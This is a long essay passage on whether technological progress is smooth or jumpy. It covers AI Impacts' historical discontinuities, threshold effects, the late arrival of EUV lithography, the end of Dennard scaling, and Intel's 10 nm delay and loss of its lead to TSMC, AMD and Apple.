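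*Description vs simulated prediction* (Korzekwa, 2020) gives the example of suspension bridges, whose record span grew from 176 to 564 metres between 1826 and 1929, an average of 3.8 metres a year. In 1931 the George Washington Bridge beat the record by more than 500 metres, a gain that would have taken over 130 years at the old rate.

AI Impacts found jumps of at least ten years in 20 of the 38 trends. In 12 trends there was at least one that was both clear and longer than a century. Ten events were responsible for these:

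- the Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC
- the steamship Great Eastern
- the first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858
- the second transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1866
- the Paris Gun of the First World War, which fired shells 25 miles into the air
- the first non-stop transatlantic flight, in 1919
- the George Washington Bridge, in 1931
- nuclear weapons, in 1945
- the first intercontinental ballistic missile, in 1957
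- a ceramic that superconducts at over 90 kelvin, in 1987

The researchers picked trends they thought likely to contain jumps, so 12 out of 38 is at best an upper bound for technology in general. Even so, these large, clear jumps accounted on average for only 14% of a trend's total progress, which fits Hanson's view. In trends with at least one such jump, the share was 38%.

Nuño Sempere used a less selected sample in *a prior for technological discontinuities*. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list, read up on each, and judged that 12 had seen a big discontinuity. He guessed that a third of these would hold up under closer study, which gives 4 in 50, and rounded this up to about 10%. He relied on his own judgement and suspected that his interest in the subject made him see too many. Still, two rough methods with opposite weaknesses both suggest that large jumps are uncommon but not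 extremely rare.

Park and Magee (2016), in *Quantitative identification of technological discontinuities using simulation modeling*, go further, arguing that nobody has demonstrated a statistically reliable discontinuity in performance and that supposed examples in fast-moving fields may come from missing data. This is a fair concern, since two early cotton gins looked more than a thousand years ahead of their trend, and AI Impacts suspects this is only because so little is known about other gins of the time. But missing data can hardly explain nuclear weapons. According to Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, explosives had taken about a thousand years to go from 0.5 to 2 times the power of TNT for their weight, and the first nuclear weapons reached about 4,500 times.

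Some of the other cases depend heavily on how one describes past progress. The Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but Grace notes that the earlier data fit an accelerating curve better, and against that curve the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead. The first telegraph cable was more than 2,000 years ahead for a 140-character message. But the cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have been faster for messages over about 1,400 words.

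The trends with a consistent straight or exponential shape were about half as likely to contain jumps as the other trends. This is mildly reassuring about chips, but partly circular, since a big jump can itself make a trend's shape inconsistent. Trends in size and other individual product features averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, against 0.7 for other measures. Grace also noticed that 15 of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and that in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. If this holds up (she calls it a quick observation), a jump is a reason to expect faster progress afterwards rather than a return to the old pace.

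### Thresholds

Two of the ten events came out of fairly steady progress. Passenger liners had been getting gradually faster for about eighty years when Alcock and Brown flew the Atlantic in 1919, at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. On AI Impacts' measure, their speed of 106 knots was 351 years ahead of the trend. But aeroplanes had been getting faster since the Wright brothers' machine of 1903, which could do about 30 miles an hour. Grace calculates that it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships if it could have crossed the ocean, but it had nothing like the 1,600 miles of range it needed. Later gains in speed didn't affect the Atlantic record until aeroplanes had the range to cross, and then all of that progress entered the record at once.

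This is a threshold effect, in which an outcome changes suddenly when a smoothly improving input passes a critical value. It produces a jump when a new technology is improving faster than the established one, but something other than the measured quantity keeps it from competing until it is well ahead on that quantity.

With the intercontinental missile, physics made the jump all but unavoidable. A ballistic missile flies unpowered most of the way, like a thrown stone, so it can go far only by going fast. If one ignores the air and the curvature of the Earth, the path that needs the least launch speed has a speed over the ground of

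√(gR/2)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and R is the distance. For a crossing of 1,600 miles this comes to about 7,000 knots. No slow version could have entered the record first and improved from there. The Soviet R-7 of 1957 travelled at about 10,000 knots and cut the shortest time for delivering a weapon between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes, a jump of around 500 years. As Grace points out, someone who had followed the speed of rockets could plausibly have predicted it.

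Thresholds also limit the argument that many small contributions keep progress smooth, because small advances average out only if each one adds to the measured result as it arrives. A commenter on Overcoming Bias objected that many of the improvements that led to the first nuclear bomb had no effect on the maximum yield individually, though together they raised it from zero to 22 kilotons.

A task with many steps works in a similar way. Suppose it has 32 steps, all of which have to succeed, and they succeed or fail independently. The chance of completing the whole task is the chance of success per step multiplied by itself 32 times:

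| Success per step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 3% |
| 0.95 | 19% |
| 0.98 | 52% |

From the first row to the last, the success rate of a single step rises by eight percentage points, while the whole task goes from nearly always failing to succeeding about half the time. AI models' benchmark scores can rise in the same way when a problem takes many steps and only the final answer counts.

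How sudden the rise looks depends a good deal on the units. The average number of steps per failure goes from 10 to 20 to 50 over the same three rows, which looks like fast but ordinary growth. The rise also depends on whether steps fail independently. If some attempts go wrong repeatedly and others not at all, more attempts will succeed from start to finish at the same average success rate per step. If workers can notice a mistake and repeat the step, the early success rate will also be higher and the later rise less steep.

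## Large changes of technology inside the trend, and the measures that broke

Aeroplanes and ballistic missiles each caused a jump when they entered their records, because no early version of either could compete. Chipmaking has also adopted fundamentally different technology several times. The largest change was the move to EUV lithography, which cut the wavelength of the light from 193 nm to 13.5 nm.

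On paper, this could have produced a large jump in density. CXRO's *EUV Lithography Science* gives the finest half-pitch that a machine can print in one exposure as about

0.25 × wavelength / NA

where NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics focus. The limit is about 34 nm for the best 193 nm machines and about 10 nm for the first EUV production machines, which have an NA of 0.33. Going straight from one limit to the other would have raised density about 11-fold, or seven years of Moore's law at once. Some people expected even more. Halfhill (2003), in *Intel Gets Extreme in 2009*, predicted features at least ten times smaller and "a significant leap forward" in density. Features a tenth as long would fit a hundred times as many transistors, which is about 13 years of progress and enough for a substantial discontinuity on AI Impacts' scale.

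### Why EUV came late

Researchers in Japan and the United States began working on EUV in the 1980s, when few people thought the industry needed it. Bell Labs proposed a version to the US government in 1986, but the reviewers replied that silicon chips would never need features as small as 100 nm (VerWey, 2024, *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography*).

By the mid-1990s, planners expected to need a new kind of lithography by 2005. EUV LLC, a consortium that Intel led from 1997, aimed to have a factory-ready extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine in 2004. In 2003, Intel was planning pilot production for 2007–2008 and mass production for 2009, with its 32 nm node. Gargini says EUV entered manufacturing in 2017, and VerWey dates the first products with EUV-made chips to 2019. By those dates, EUV was eight to ten years late on Intel's schedule and well over a decade late on the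 consortium's.

Glass and air absorb EUV light, so engineers could not simply adapt the existing machines. An EUV machine works in a vacuum, where a laser hits 50,000 droplets of tin a second and turns each one into a plasma that emits EUV light. Mirrors direct the light to the mask, which is also a mirror, and then to the wafer.

The light source was the main obstacle to EUV. Semiconductor Engineering's *Why EUV Is So Difficult* reports that delays with the source pushed EUV back from one node to the next. Each part of the wafer needs a certain amount of light, so a dim source makes the machine slow. An early paper, *Extreme Ultraviolet (EUV) Sources for Lithography based on Synchrotron Radiation*, put the requirement at 50 watts. Farrar, La Fontaine and colleagues (2012), in *Advances in EUV light sources*, reported that the sources in chipmakers' factories produced only 20 watts. According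 to ERC Association's *EUV ERC Industry Partner Achieves Milestone in EUV Lithography*, ASML reached 250 watts in 2017, which by then was the goal. That was five times the early requirement.

The machines became about 2,600 times faster in eleven years, doubling in speed about once a year. The first prototype, in 2006, needed more than 21 hours to expose a single wafer, while machines could expose 125 an hour by 2017, according to *Extreme UV Keeps Pace with Moore's Law*. For most of that time the gains had no effect on chip density, because a factory can't use a machine that takes hours to expose each wafer. A similar threshold effect kept early aeroplanes out of the Atlantic speed record.

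The mirrors and masks were difficult too. A mirror enlarged to the size of Germany would have imperfections measured in millimetres, according to Works in Progress' *The world's most complex machine* (2026). Tin debris coated the mirror that collects the light until ASML and TSMC halved the size of the droplets so that less tin flew off. A blank mask has about 80 layers, and all of them must be nearly free of defects. Halfhill describes prototype equipment that could find bumps 11 nm high on a six-inch blank. In 2005 a conference speaker predicted that nobody would ever print a wafer for profit with EUV.

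### How the old light lasted

In 2001 the industry expected to have to replace optical lithography, the existing lens-based method, sooner than it did. ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2001 Edition Lithography* (2001) scheduled a half-pitch of 45 nm for 2010 and described it as beyond the reach of optical lithography. Levinson (2002), of the chipmaker AMD, agreed that optical lithography would not reach 45 nm unless "some invention" significantly changed how the industry practised it.

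That invention was immersion lithography. Nikon, a Japanese rival of ASML, was trying to move to 157 nm light. This needs lenses made of calcium fluoride, a brittle crystal that tends to crack under heat. Burn Lin, a researcher at TSMC, advised ASML to keep its 193 nm light and put a layer of water between the lens and the wafer. Water shortens the wavelength of that light to about 134 nm, so it could print finer patterns than Nikon's 157 nm light. Nikon abandoned 157 nm in 2005.

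Manufacturers got below the limit of about 34 nm by repeated patterning. They printed every second line, then the lines in between, and repeated the process for finer patterns. But each pass takes time, needs another mask and adds a chance of defects. ASML estimates that a "7 nm" chip takes 34 lithography steps with the older light and nine with EUV, according to VerWey.

Density depended little on EUV in these years. Intel's 2003 schedule called for the 32 nm node to use EUV in 2009, but by Kyu's dates the node came out in March 2010, without EUV. Node names are a poor guide to size, but the half-pitch also stayed close to schedule. The 2001 roadmap called for a half-pitch of 45 nm in 2010 and 32 nm in 2013, and Intel's "22 nm" chips reached 40 nm in 2012, about a year behind the roadmap.

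Immersion lithography worked so well that EUV became less urgent. Halfhill had warned that this might happen, since manufacturers would postpone an expensive change of equipment as long as the old equipment could do the job.

### Whether density rose faster with EUV

Density did not visibly accelerate when EUV entered production. Richard Jones's plot of the smallest possible transistor area, in *Moore's Law, past and future*, shows density continuing roughly along its earlier path through the 2010s, then slowing after 2020, just after EUV arrived. The plot has only one point per node and switches data sources between 2014 and 2017, so it can't rule out a small jump. But a jump equal to seven years of progress, let alone thirteen, would be obvious.

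The most likely explanation is that companies choose the density and date of a node first and then look for tools that can achieve them. The evidence for this is indirect but fairly consistent. The 2001 roadmap set a half-pitch for each year and then listed several rival methods that might reach it, including EUV. IEEE Spectrum's *EUV Lithography Is Brightening Up* reports that TSMC planned to "exercise" EUV at 7 nm and rely on it for high-volume production at 5 nm. That gave the company a chance to learn to use the machines on a node it could also make without them. It had been less confident of managing without EUV in 2012, when New Electronics' *ASML claims EUV sales, technology progress* quoted the president of its European branch as saying that after 20 nm "it will have to be EUV".

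Once a company has fixed the density, a better tool mainly makes that density cheaper or easier to achieve. *EUV Source for Lithography in HVM* (Fomenkov, 2019), a presentation by an ASML engineer, cites Samsung's claims that EUV lowers patterning costs and lets a full factory produce more chips. These are promotional claims, but they fit the reduction from 34 steps to nine. New tools also tend to enter production gradually. Halfhill notes that manufacturers typically use the most advanced lithography for only the two to four most critical layers.

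EUV was still important. Without it, a "5 nm" chip might need as many as a hundred steps, according to Works in Progress, and density growth would probably have slowed sooner. A plot of what happened can't show that effect.

The change was much more abrupt for the toolmakers. Nikon gave up developing EUV machines in 2011, and ASML now has about 90% of the lithography market and all of the market for EUV. The expected price of an EUV machine rose from $15–20 million in 2001 to $120 million for the first preproduction model in 2010. Chipmakers that can't afford one, or can't buy one because of export restrictions, as in China, have to use the older deep-ultraviolet light.

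### New shapes of transistor

The transistor has also changed shape twice. In the older, planar design, a gate on top of a flat channel controls the current flowing through it. As the channel gets shorter, the gate loses control and current leaks through even when the transistor is off. In a FinFET, which Intel put into production in 2011, the channel stands up like a fin and the gate covers its sides as well as its top. In a gate-all-around transistor, the gate surrounds the channel completely.

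Density rose no faster than before when Intel adopted the FinFET. Its first FinFET node, 22 nm, raised density 1.6-fold, the same as each of the four nodes before it, although Flamm suspects that Intel smoothed these figures. In Jones's plot, the FinFET kept the trend going for about another decade. Researchers had proposed the design long before manufacturers needed it, so the industry had a replacement available when the flat transistor reached its limits.

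TSMC switched to gate-all-around transistors with N2 in late 2025, and density rose by only about 15%. Jones reports that the IEEE roadmap includes a design planned for 2031 that stacks the two types of transistor in a logic circuit, which would roughly double density. After several years of small gains, even a doubling might do little more than return density to its earlier trend.

### Why clock speed stopped rising

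A processor's clock speed is the number of cycles it completes per second. It rose along with density until the mid-2000s because of the relationships that Robert Dennard had worked out in 1974, now known as Dennard scaling. The power a transistor uses in switching is proportional to

capacitance × voltage² × frequency

Capacitance is the amount of charge the transistor has to move for each volt. At a new node, capacitance and voltage both fall to 0.7 times their old values, and the smaller transistor can switch 1/0.7 times as fast. Its power becomes

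0.7 × 0.7² × (1/0.7) = 0.49

Each transistor uses about half as much power and takes up half as much area, so a square millimetre of chip produces as much heat as before. Designers therefore got twice as many transistors in the same area and ran them 43% faster without making the chip hotter.

This worked only while the voltage kept falling. At a low enough voltage, a transistor no longer switches off properly and wastes power all the time. The insulating layer under the gate was also becoming so thin that current leaked through it, a problem that Carver Mead of Caltech had predicted in 1971, according to Gargini. If the voltage stays the same while everything else shrinks, each transistor uses as much power as before:

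0.7 × 1 × (1/0.7) = 1

With twice as many transistors in the same area, the chip then produces twice as much heat per square millimetre at every node.

Engineers had predicted a power limit as early as 1989, and Gargini says Intel's Prescott processor reached the practical limit of 115 to 130 watts in 2003. An analysis in the magazine Asterisk finds that clock speeds have been flat since 2004. A customer who judged progress by clock speed would have seen it stop, but by Intel's figures, density rose about 14-fold over the five nodes from 90 nm to 14 nm. Under Dennard's rules, clock speed should have risen sixfold over the same period.

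Chipmakers began putting several processor cores on each chip in 2005. Extra cores help only if the work can be done in parallel, and performance rose more slowly than before. According to Gargini, specialized chips such as graphics processors later brought performance growth back close to its historical rate. His chart comes from Nvidia, which sells graphics processors, and performance on selected parallel tasks is a different measure from the speed of a general-purpose processor.

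### Whether transistors still get cheaper

People disagree about when transistors stopped getting cheaper. Asterisk, using data from the consultancy International Business Strategies, says the cost per transistor stopped falling with the 28 nm node in 2011 and has risen since. Kressel, in *The end of Moore's Law?*, also says that unit costs are starting to rise, so that only products with high sales or demanding performance requirements justify the newest processes. But Flamm's figures from Intel show the cost still falling at 14 nm.

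Both accounts could be right for different companies. Intel was describing its own manufacturing costs to its shareholders, while a chip designer pays what a foundry charges. Designers' complaints about the 20/22 nm generation, and Nvidia's and AMD's decisions to skip it, suggest that the problem was real for at least some customers. Intel also had a reason to present its costs favourably, so its figures aren't enough to establish what happened to costs across the industry.

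Smaller density gains have since made it harder to lower the cost per transistor. When density doubles, the cost of processing the same area of silicon can double before transistors become more expensive. N2 increases density by 15%, so transistors become more expensive if that processing cost rises by more than 15%.

### Memory cells and the slowdown in density

Processors keep the data they need most quickly in SRAM, memory on the same chip as the logic circuits. SRAM cells hardly shrank between TSMC's "5 nm" and "3 nm" generations. TSMC and Intel claim about 38 megabits per square millimetre for their "2 nm"-class processes, a gain of just under 20% after a long gap. DRAM density is also growing more slowly, and now takes roughly a decade to double.

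When memory stops shrinking, the rest of the chip gains less from a new node. Suppose half of a chip is SRAM and half is logic, and a new process makes logic 1.6 times as dense but leaves the SRAM unchanged. The chip shrinks to

0.5 / 1.6 + 0.5 = 0.81

of its old area, so its overall density rises by only 23%. Memory now takes up 62% of the chip, and the same improvement in logic at the next node will help even less.

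The densest chips of TSMC's "3 nm" generation have about 35% more transistors per unit of area than the densest of its "5 nm" generation, which appeared in 2020. With N2's 15% increase, density rises by a factor of 1.55 between 2020 and 2026, or doubles every nine or ten years. This estimate is rough because it combines the density of finished chips with a company's claim about a typical mix of circuits. Kressel similarly reports that industry sources expect the next doubling to take ten years.

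The spacing of the wires suggests a similar rate. Gargini put the half-pitch of the most advanced processes at about 12 nm in 2023, and expected 8 nm around the end of the decade. The IEEE roadmap has since moved 8 nm from 2028 to 2033. Going from 12 to 8 nm in ten years would raise density by a factor of 2.25, a little more than one doubling. Kressel cites a paper that Gargini co-wrote, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent estimates would be. Neither figure fully includes the gains from stacking transistors.

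The wavelength of EUV light isn't yet the limiting factor. *Extreme ultraviolet lithography reaches 5 nm resolution* (2024) describes laboratory patterns finer than any in the roadmap's projections for factory printing through 2033. Manufacturing such patterns quickly and cheaply is a separate problem, as is making transistors that work at that size.

### Which measure counts as progress

Over the past two decades, density, clock speed, cost and memory size have followed different paths, so whether chip progress looks smooth depends on which one you plot. Density stayed close to its trend for about 15 years after clock speed levelled off, partly because companies were aiming at density and had several ways to raise it, while a single limit on heat was enough to stop clock speed from rising.

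Kressel thinks that no single measure captures progress in computing, because improvements keep shifting from one part of the system to another. Nvidia's H100 AI chip supports his view. Jones notes that smaller transistors account for only a fraction of its improvement over earlier generations, and that much of the rest comes from more efficient ways of representing numbers and doing arithmetic.

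This flexibility makes it easy to defend a trend after the fact. Moore's 1965 estimate concerned the number of components that minimized the cost of each one. If the International Business Strategies figures are right, cheaper transistors stopped driving that trend in 2011, but people could still say that Moore's law held by plotting density, and later the performance of whole systems. A forecast of smooth progress is much easier to test if forecasters specify the measure in advance.

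## Intel's 10 nm delay and the loss of its lead

Until the mid-2010s, Intel usually reached each new node before other makers of logic chips. It lost that position with its 10 nm process, which it first planned for 2015 but didn't sell in volume until 2019. TSMC kept increasing transistor density in the meantime, so the industry's highest density kept rising even though Intel's stayed flat.

### A schedule that slipped by four years

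In September 2012 Mark Bohr, who directed process architecture at Intel, told a developer conference that 14 nm production would be ready by the end of 2013 and that 10 nm processors would follow in 2015, according to CRN's *Intel Charts Course To 10nm Chips By 2015* (2012). The 14 nm node was late. *Tick Tock On The Rocks* (Howse and Smith, 2015) dates its launch to the last quarter of 2014, two and a half years after 22 nm. By then Intel was planning volume production of 10 nm chips for late 2016.

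On an earnings call in July 2015, Intel's chief executive, Brian Krzanich, said that the last two node transitions had taken closer to two and a half years than two. He postponed the first 10 nm product, Cannonlake, to the second half of 2017 and filled the gap with Kaby Lake, a third family of 14 nm processors, so Intel could no longer keep to its tick-tock cycle. Intel still hoped to return to a two-year interval after 10 nm, which would have put 7 nm in volume production in 2019.

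The date hadn't moved by March 2017, when *10 nm technology leadership*, a presentation by an Intel vice-president (Mistry, 2017), described 10 nm as on track to start manufacturing in the second half of the year. But in December the chip analyst James (2017) noted that no Intel 10 nm product had reached the market, although TSMC and Samsung were both selling chips labelled 10 nm.

In April 2018, Intel postponed volume production of 10 nm chips to 2019. Its first 10 nm chip appeared the next month, a low-power laptop processor sold only in China with much of the chip disabled. The Ice Lake family, Intel's first 10 nm laptop processors to ship in volume, arrived in the second half of 2019. The node was three years late if measured by the first sale, or four if measured by volume shipments.

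Many customers had to wait longer. In July 2020, Intel planned to release its first 10 nm server processor at the end of that year and its first 10 nm desktop processor in the second half of 2021 (Intel, 2020). Its 14 nm desktop processors had arrived only in mid-2015, so desktop buyers would have waited about six years for the move to 10 nm.

In the same announcement, on 23 July 2020, Intel said that processors on the next node, 7 nm, would arrive about six months later than planned because yield was about twelve months behind its internal target. The first would now ship in late 2022 or early 2023, according to SiliconANGLE (2020), at least three years later than Intel had hoped in 2015. Intel's shares fell by about 9% in after-hours trading, Wccftech (2020) reported, even though the company had just announced record second-quarter revenue, up 20% on the year before. The new delay was short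 compared with the one at 10 nm, but it was probably alarming because it suggested that the problems at 10 nm had not been a one-off.

### The 2.7-fold target

Intel wanted 10 nm to be 2.7 times as dense as 14 nm, well above the usual doubling. According to Mistry's slides, printing a layer in several passes makes every wafer more expensive, so a node has to fit more transistors on each wafer to reduce the cost per transistor. Intel chose to take bigger steps less often while keeping the same average rate of progress, which it called "hyper scaling".

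A 2.7-fold increase is 1.43 doublings, which take 2.9 years at Moore's rate of one doubling every two years. Had Intel started selling 10 nm chips in late 2017, three years after 14 nm, it would have been almost on trend. Intel took nearly five years, so the "jump" on AI Impacts' measure was about minus two years. Outsiders already doubted the schedule in 2017, when TOP500's *Intel Holds Pep Rally for Moore's Law* put Intel's nodes three to four years apart. At four years, even a 2.7-fold step is too small to keep up with Moore's rate.

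Intel's slides also show where the 2.7 came from. Designers build logic from small standard blocks called cells. Intel planned to reduce the distance between gates from 70 to 54 nm and the height of a cell from 399 to 272 nm, which shrinks the area to

(54 / 70) × (272 / 399) = 0.53

of its old size. That alone gives 1.9 times the density, or roughly a normal node. Two changes of layout supplied the rest. One moved the electrical contact for the gate from beside the transistor to directly on top of it, which saved about 10% of the area. The other separated neighbouring cells with one inactive "dummy" gate instead of two, which saved about 20%. Multiplying 0.53 by 0.9 and 0.8 gives 0.38, close to Intel's own figure of 0.37, and 1 / 0.37 is 2.7.

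Even the ordinary part of the shrink needed new methods. Intel wanted to reduce the pitch of its tightest wires from 52 nm to 36 nm. The new half-pitch, 18 nm, was about half the finest that the best 193 nm machines could print in one exposure. Printing half the lines at a time would barely have been enough even in theory. Intel instead used self-aligned quadruple patterning, in which a factory coats the sides of each printed line, removes the line to leave the coatings as two finer lines, and repeats the process to get four. Mistry claimed this as a world first. Intel also replaced copper with cobalt in some of the finest wiring, as WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2017 + ISSCC 2018* describes.

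Intel expected a smaller gain for a whole processor, 2.3-fold rather than 2.7-fold. The processor would shrink to 0.43 of its old area, and its on-chip memory cells only to about 0.6. In the same slides, the whole-processor gains for earlier nodes are 1.6, 1.6 and 2.2, very close to the figures Flamm took from Intel's report to its shareholders. So 10 nm would have been the biggest step in the series on either measure, though by a smaller margin for whole chips.

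The risk in such a step is that every part of it has to work before the company can sell any of it. Suppose a node depends on four new techniques, each with an 80% chance of being ready on schedule, independently of the others. The chance that all four are ready is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.41

If the company spreads the new techniques over two nodes, the first node has a 64% chance of being on time. If one of the later techniques fails, customers can still buy the first node while the engineers fix it. If all the techniques were in one node, customers would get nothing new in the meantime. The 80% figure is invented, and real techniques are not independent, since a problem with fine wiring also affects the contacts that join it. But the direction of the effect doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

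### Competing explanations

In July 2015, Krzanich blamed the delay on lithography, saying that printing was getting harder with each shrink and that the number of multiple-patterning steps was growing (CDRinfo, 2015). CDRinfo expected 10 nm to need three passes on each of three to five wiring layers, where earlier nodes had needed two passes. Lithography certainly contributed to the delay, since extra passes introduce extra defects.

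I don't think Intel's decision to go ahead without EUV can be the main cause of the delay, although EUV could have printed many of those layers in one pass.

TSMC didn't use EUV for its first 7 nm chips either, and it reached about 90% of Intel's density in 2018. Intel planned to use EUV for its own 7 nm process, but that process was still late. According to *Intel shares dive on continued manufacturing woes*, Bob Swan, Krzanich's successor, attributed the delay to a "defect mode" that lowered yield. He said Intel had found the cause and saw no fundamental obstacle.

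Howse and Smith saw the 2015 delay as part of a wider slowdown. TSMC and Samsung were also behind, because their 20 nm chips leaked too much current and many customers stayed on 28 nm. This view was reasonable in 2015, but TSMC then brought out 10 nm and 7 nm chips in consecutive years.

According to WikiChip Fuse, Intel was making larger density gains at each node to make up for the longer intervals between nodes. This explanation fits the later record better. By WikiChip Fuse's count, density rose nearly sevenfold in the seven years from 22 nm in 2011 to the start of 10 nm in 2018, compared with about elevenfold under Moore's law. The strategy's weakness is that a late node creates pressure for a bigger next step, which is then more likely to be late.

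The size of Intel's step is probably the best single explanation for the delay, because TSMC made a similar advance in smaller steps. TSMC's move from 10 to 7 nm raised density about 1.7 times, and its tightest wires were 40 nm apart, slightly looser than Intel's 36 nm. However, this compares only two companies, and Intel has not published the yield figures that would show how much each technique contributed.

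### Intel and TSMC compared

The table gives densities in millions of transistors per square millimetre. The trend column starts with the density of Intel's 14 nm process and doubles it every two years. Intel's figures come from Mistry, while TSMC's are outside estimates, which vary considerably for 5 nm. All the figures are for tightly packed logic, so finished chips are less dense.

| Year | Two-year trend | Intel, in volume production | TSMC, latest full node |
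|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 37.5 | 37.5 (14 nm) | |
| 2017 | 106 | 37.5 | 52.5 (10 nm) |
| 2018 | 150 | 37.5 | about 91 (7 nm) |
| 2019 | 212 | 100.8 (10 nm) | about 91 |
| 2020 | 300 | 100.8 | 140 to 170 (5 nm) |

In 2018 Intel was four years behind the trend, and TSMC was about a year and a half behind. TSMC's 5 nm process was roughly two years behind in 2020, so the best available density had also fallen behind the trend, but it was still rising. Between 2014 and 2020 it doubled about every three years. That is slower than Moore's law and close to the 2.9 years that Intel's finished processors had averaged between 130 and 22 nm, although the two figures measure different things. A plot of only the best available density would show a modest slowdown, but not that the company that had been leading had stalled.

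In March 2017 Intel claimed that its 10 nm process was a full generation ahead of other companies' 10 nm processes. This was correct on density, since Intel's process fit 100.8 million transistors per square millimeter, almost twice TSMC's 52.5 million. But TSMC's process went into products that year, and Intel's took two more years, by which time TSMC was selling 7 nm chips.

The table also overstates Intel's recovery in 2019. Intel's 10 nm process was slightly denser on paper than TSMC's 7 nm, but that year Intel used it only for laptop processors. A company buying servers therefore had to choose between Intel chips with 37.5 million transistors per square millimetre and rival chips with about 91 million.

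### What AMD and Apple did

Those rival chips came from AMD, long the smaller of the two main suppliers of PC and server processors. AMD designs chips but no longer owns factories. When GlobalFoundries abandoned its 7 nm process in 2018, AMD moved its leading processors to TSMC, and in the summer of 2019 it launched 7 nm chips for desktops and servers.

Mercury Research, a firm that tracks processor shipments, gives AMD the following shares of the server market in the last quarter of each year:

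| Year | AMD's share of server processors |
|---|---|
| 2017 | 0.8% |
| 2018 | 3.2% |
| 2019 | 4.5% |
| 2020 | 7.1% |
| 2021 | 10.7% |
| 2022 | 17.6% |
| 2023 | 23.1% |

AMD's share quadrupled in 2018, a small gain of 2.4 percentage points, before it had any manufacturing advantage. Its server chips at the time used GlobalFoundries' 14 nm process, which was no denser than Intel's. The gain came from lower prices and a new processor design, Zen, introduced in 2017.

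The 2019 chips combined a better process with a better design. AMD doubled the maximum number of cores per server processor from 32 to 64, and said that each core did about 15% more work per clock cycle. The 15% gain came mostly from the design. The extra cores needed 7 nm transistors, which take up less space and use less power, but they also depended on AMD dividing the processor into several small chips. A small chip is less likely to contain a defect, which helps on a new process with imperfect yield. AMD also kept the circuits that gain little from shrinking on a separate 14 nm chip. This design let AMD use TSMC's new node earlier and more cheaply than it could have with one large chip, so the credit can't be divided neatly between the two companies.

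Design problems later contributed to Intel's loss of its lead. In July 2020, Intel planned to deliver Sapphire Rapids, a 10 nm server processor, in the second half of 2021, but it did not launch the chip until January 2023. By then Intel had been making 10 nm chips in volume for more than three years, so the process was probably not the main cause of the delay. AMD gained almost seven percentage points of market share in 2022, more than in 2019 and 2020 combined.

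Sales shifted much more slowly than the technology. AMD had a large density advantage in servers from August 2019, yet its share was only 7.1% at the end of 2020. Large buyers test new processors for a long time before ordering many of them, and AMD had to compete for space in TSMC's factories. Intel's sales figures would have been a very poor early warning, since its data-centre revenue was still growing by 43% a year in the quarter when it announced the 7 nm delay.

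Apple's change was more abrupt. In June 2020, a month before that announcement, Apple said it would replace the Intel processors in its Macs with its own designs, and in November it released the first, the M1, on TSMC's 5 nm process. Someone who replaced a 14 nm Intel Mac with an M1 Mac that winter got roughly four times the transistor density in one purchase. Intel's delays made the switch more attractive, because TSMC could offer Apple a much denser process than Intel could. The delays can't be the only reason for Apple's decision, since it had been designing its own phone chips for ten years and had good reasons to want the same control over its computers.

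### 18A and the government's stake

Intel considered using other companies' factories after the 7 nm delay, and The Next Platform speculated about an alliance with GlobalFoundries and Samsung to compete with TSMC. In 2021 Intel chose instead to try to regain the lead and to become a foundry for outside customers. The plan depended heavily on its 18A process, which Intel markets as 1.8 nm-class.

Intel again introduced two large changes together in its 18A process. 18A is Intel's first production process with gate-all-around transistors, and it also delivers power through the back of the chip, which leaves more room for signal wires on the front (Tom's Hardware, *Intel's pivotal 18A process is making steady progress, but still lags behind*, 2025). TSMC adopted only the new transistor with N2 and left backside power for A16. This time, Intel reduced the risk by first testing backside power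 on chips with its older transistors.

Volume production of 18A began in the second half of 2025, at about the same time as TSMC's N2, so Intel was again launching a new generation alongside its main rival. In October 2025 Intel's finance chief, David Zinsner, said yield was high enough to supply customers but too low for normal profit margins, and he did not expect it to reach an industry-acceptable level until 2027. In March 2026 some wafers were still producing far fewer working chips than others, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel CEO embraces its 18A node for external customers* (2026).

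By November, chief executive Lip-Bu Tan put the yield at 70%, and said it had been "horrible" when he took over in March 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Intel 18A yields hit 70% as company signs Microsoft as EMIB customer* calls 70% reasonable for a new process at this stage, but points out that Tan didn't say whether he was counting all working chips or only those good enough to sell. The figure also means little without the size of the chip.

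Outside customers were slower to arrive. In July 2026 an analyst quoted in NDTV Profit's *Intel's Rosy Results Still Leave Questions About Customers* was still waiting for a signed contract. Tan announced the first contract in November, for an improved version called 18A-P, without naming the customer, according to Mint's *Intel lands first 18A chip customer, takes on TSMC*. In 2024 Microsoft had publicly committed to using 18A, but that commitment evidently wasn't an order.

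Intel's foundry business still loses money and appears to earn little from outside customers. Intel (2026) reported foundry revenue of $6.7 billion for the third quarter, but subtracted $6.3 billion for sales between its own divisions. If nearly all of that was the foundry's work for Intel's product groups, outside customers paid the foundry only a few hundred million dollars. The division lost $1.9 billion in the quarter, down from $2.3 billion a year earlier, according to Hardwareluxx's *Das Datacenter-Geschäft als Retter* (2026).

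The US government became a large shareholder while the outcome was still uncertain. In August 2025 Intel (2025) announced that the government would invest $8.9 billion in its shares to support chipmaking in the United States. The money would come from existing funding, with $5.7 billion from grants that the government had awarded but not yet paid and $3.2 billion from Secure Enclave, a programme for making chips for government use. The government would get 433.3 million shares at $20.47 each, or 9.9% of the company, with no seat on the board.

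Intel issued about 275 million of these shares to the government when the deal closed and set aside about 159 million to release as the Secure Enclave payments arrive, according to *How Trump Used Chip Funding to Secure a U.S. Stake in Intel* (Kasanmascheff, 2026). In exchange, the government dropped the construction and production milestones attached to the $5.7 billion. Intel therefore got its money sooner, but the government gave up a way to hold it to a schedule.

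Accounts of the deal differ sharply. Intel presented it as a sign of the government's confidence. A shareholder lawsuit cites Intel's notes of a call in which a Commerce Department lawyer warned of unpredictable consequences if the board refused, and a commentary in the Los Angeles Times (2026) calls the deal the result of a threat to a company desperate for cash. The same commentary partly blames Intel's weakness on its failure to benefit from the AI boom, which involved products as well as manufacturing. The 10 nm delay helped put Intel in this position, but it doesn't fully explain why the company needed the money in 2025.

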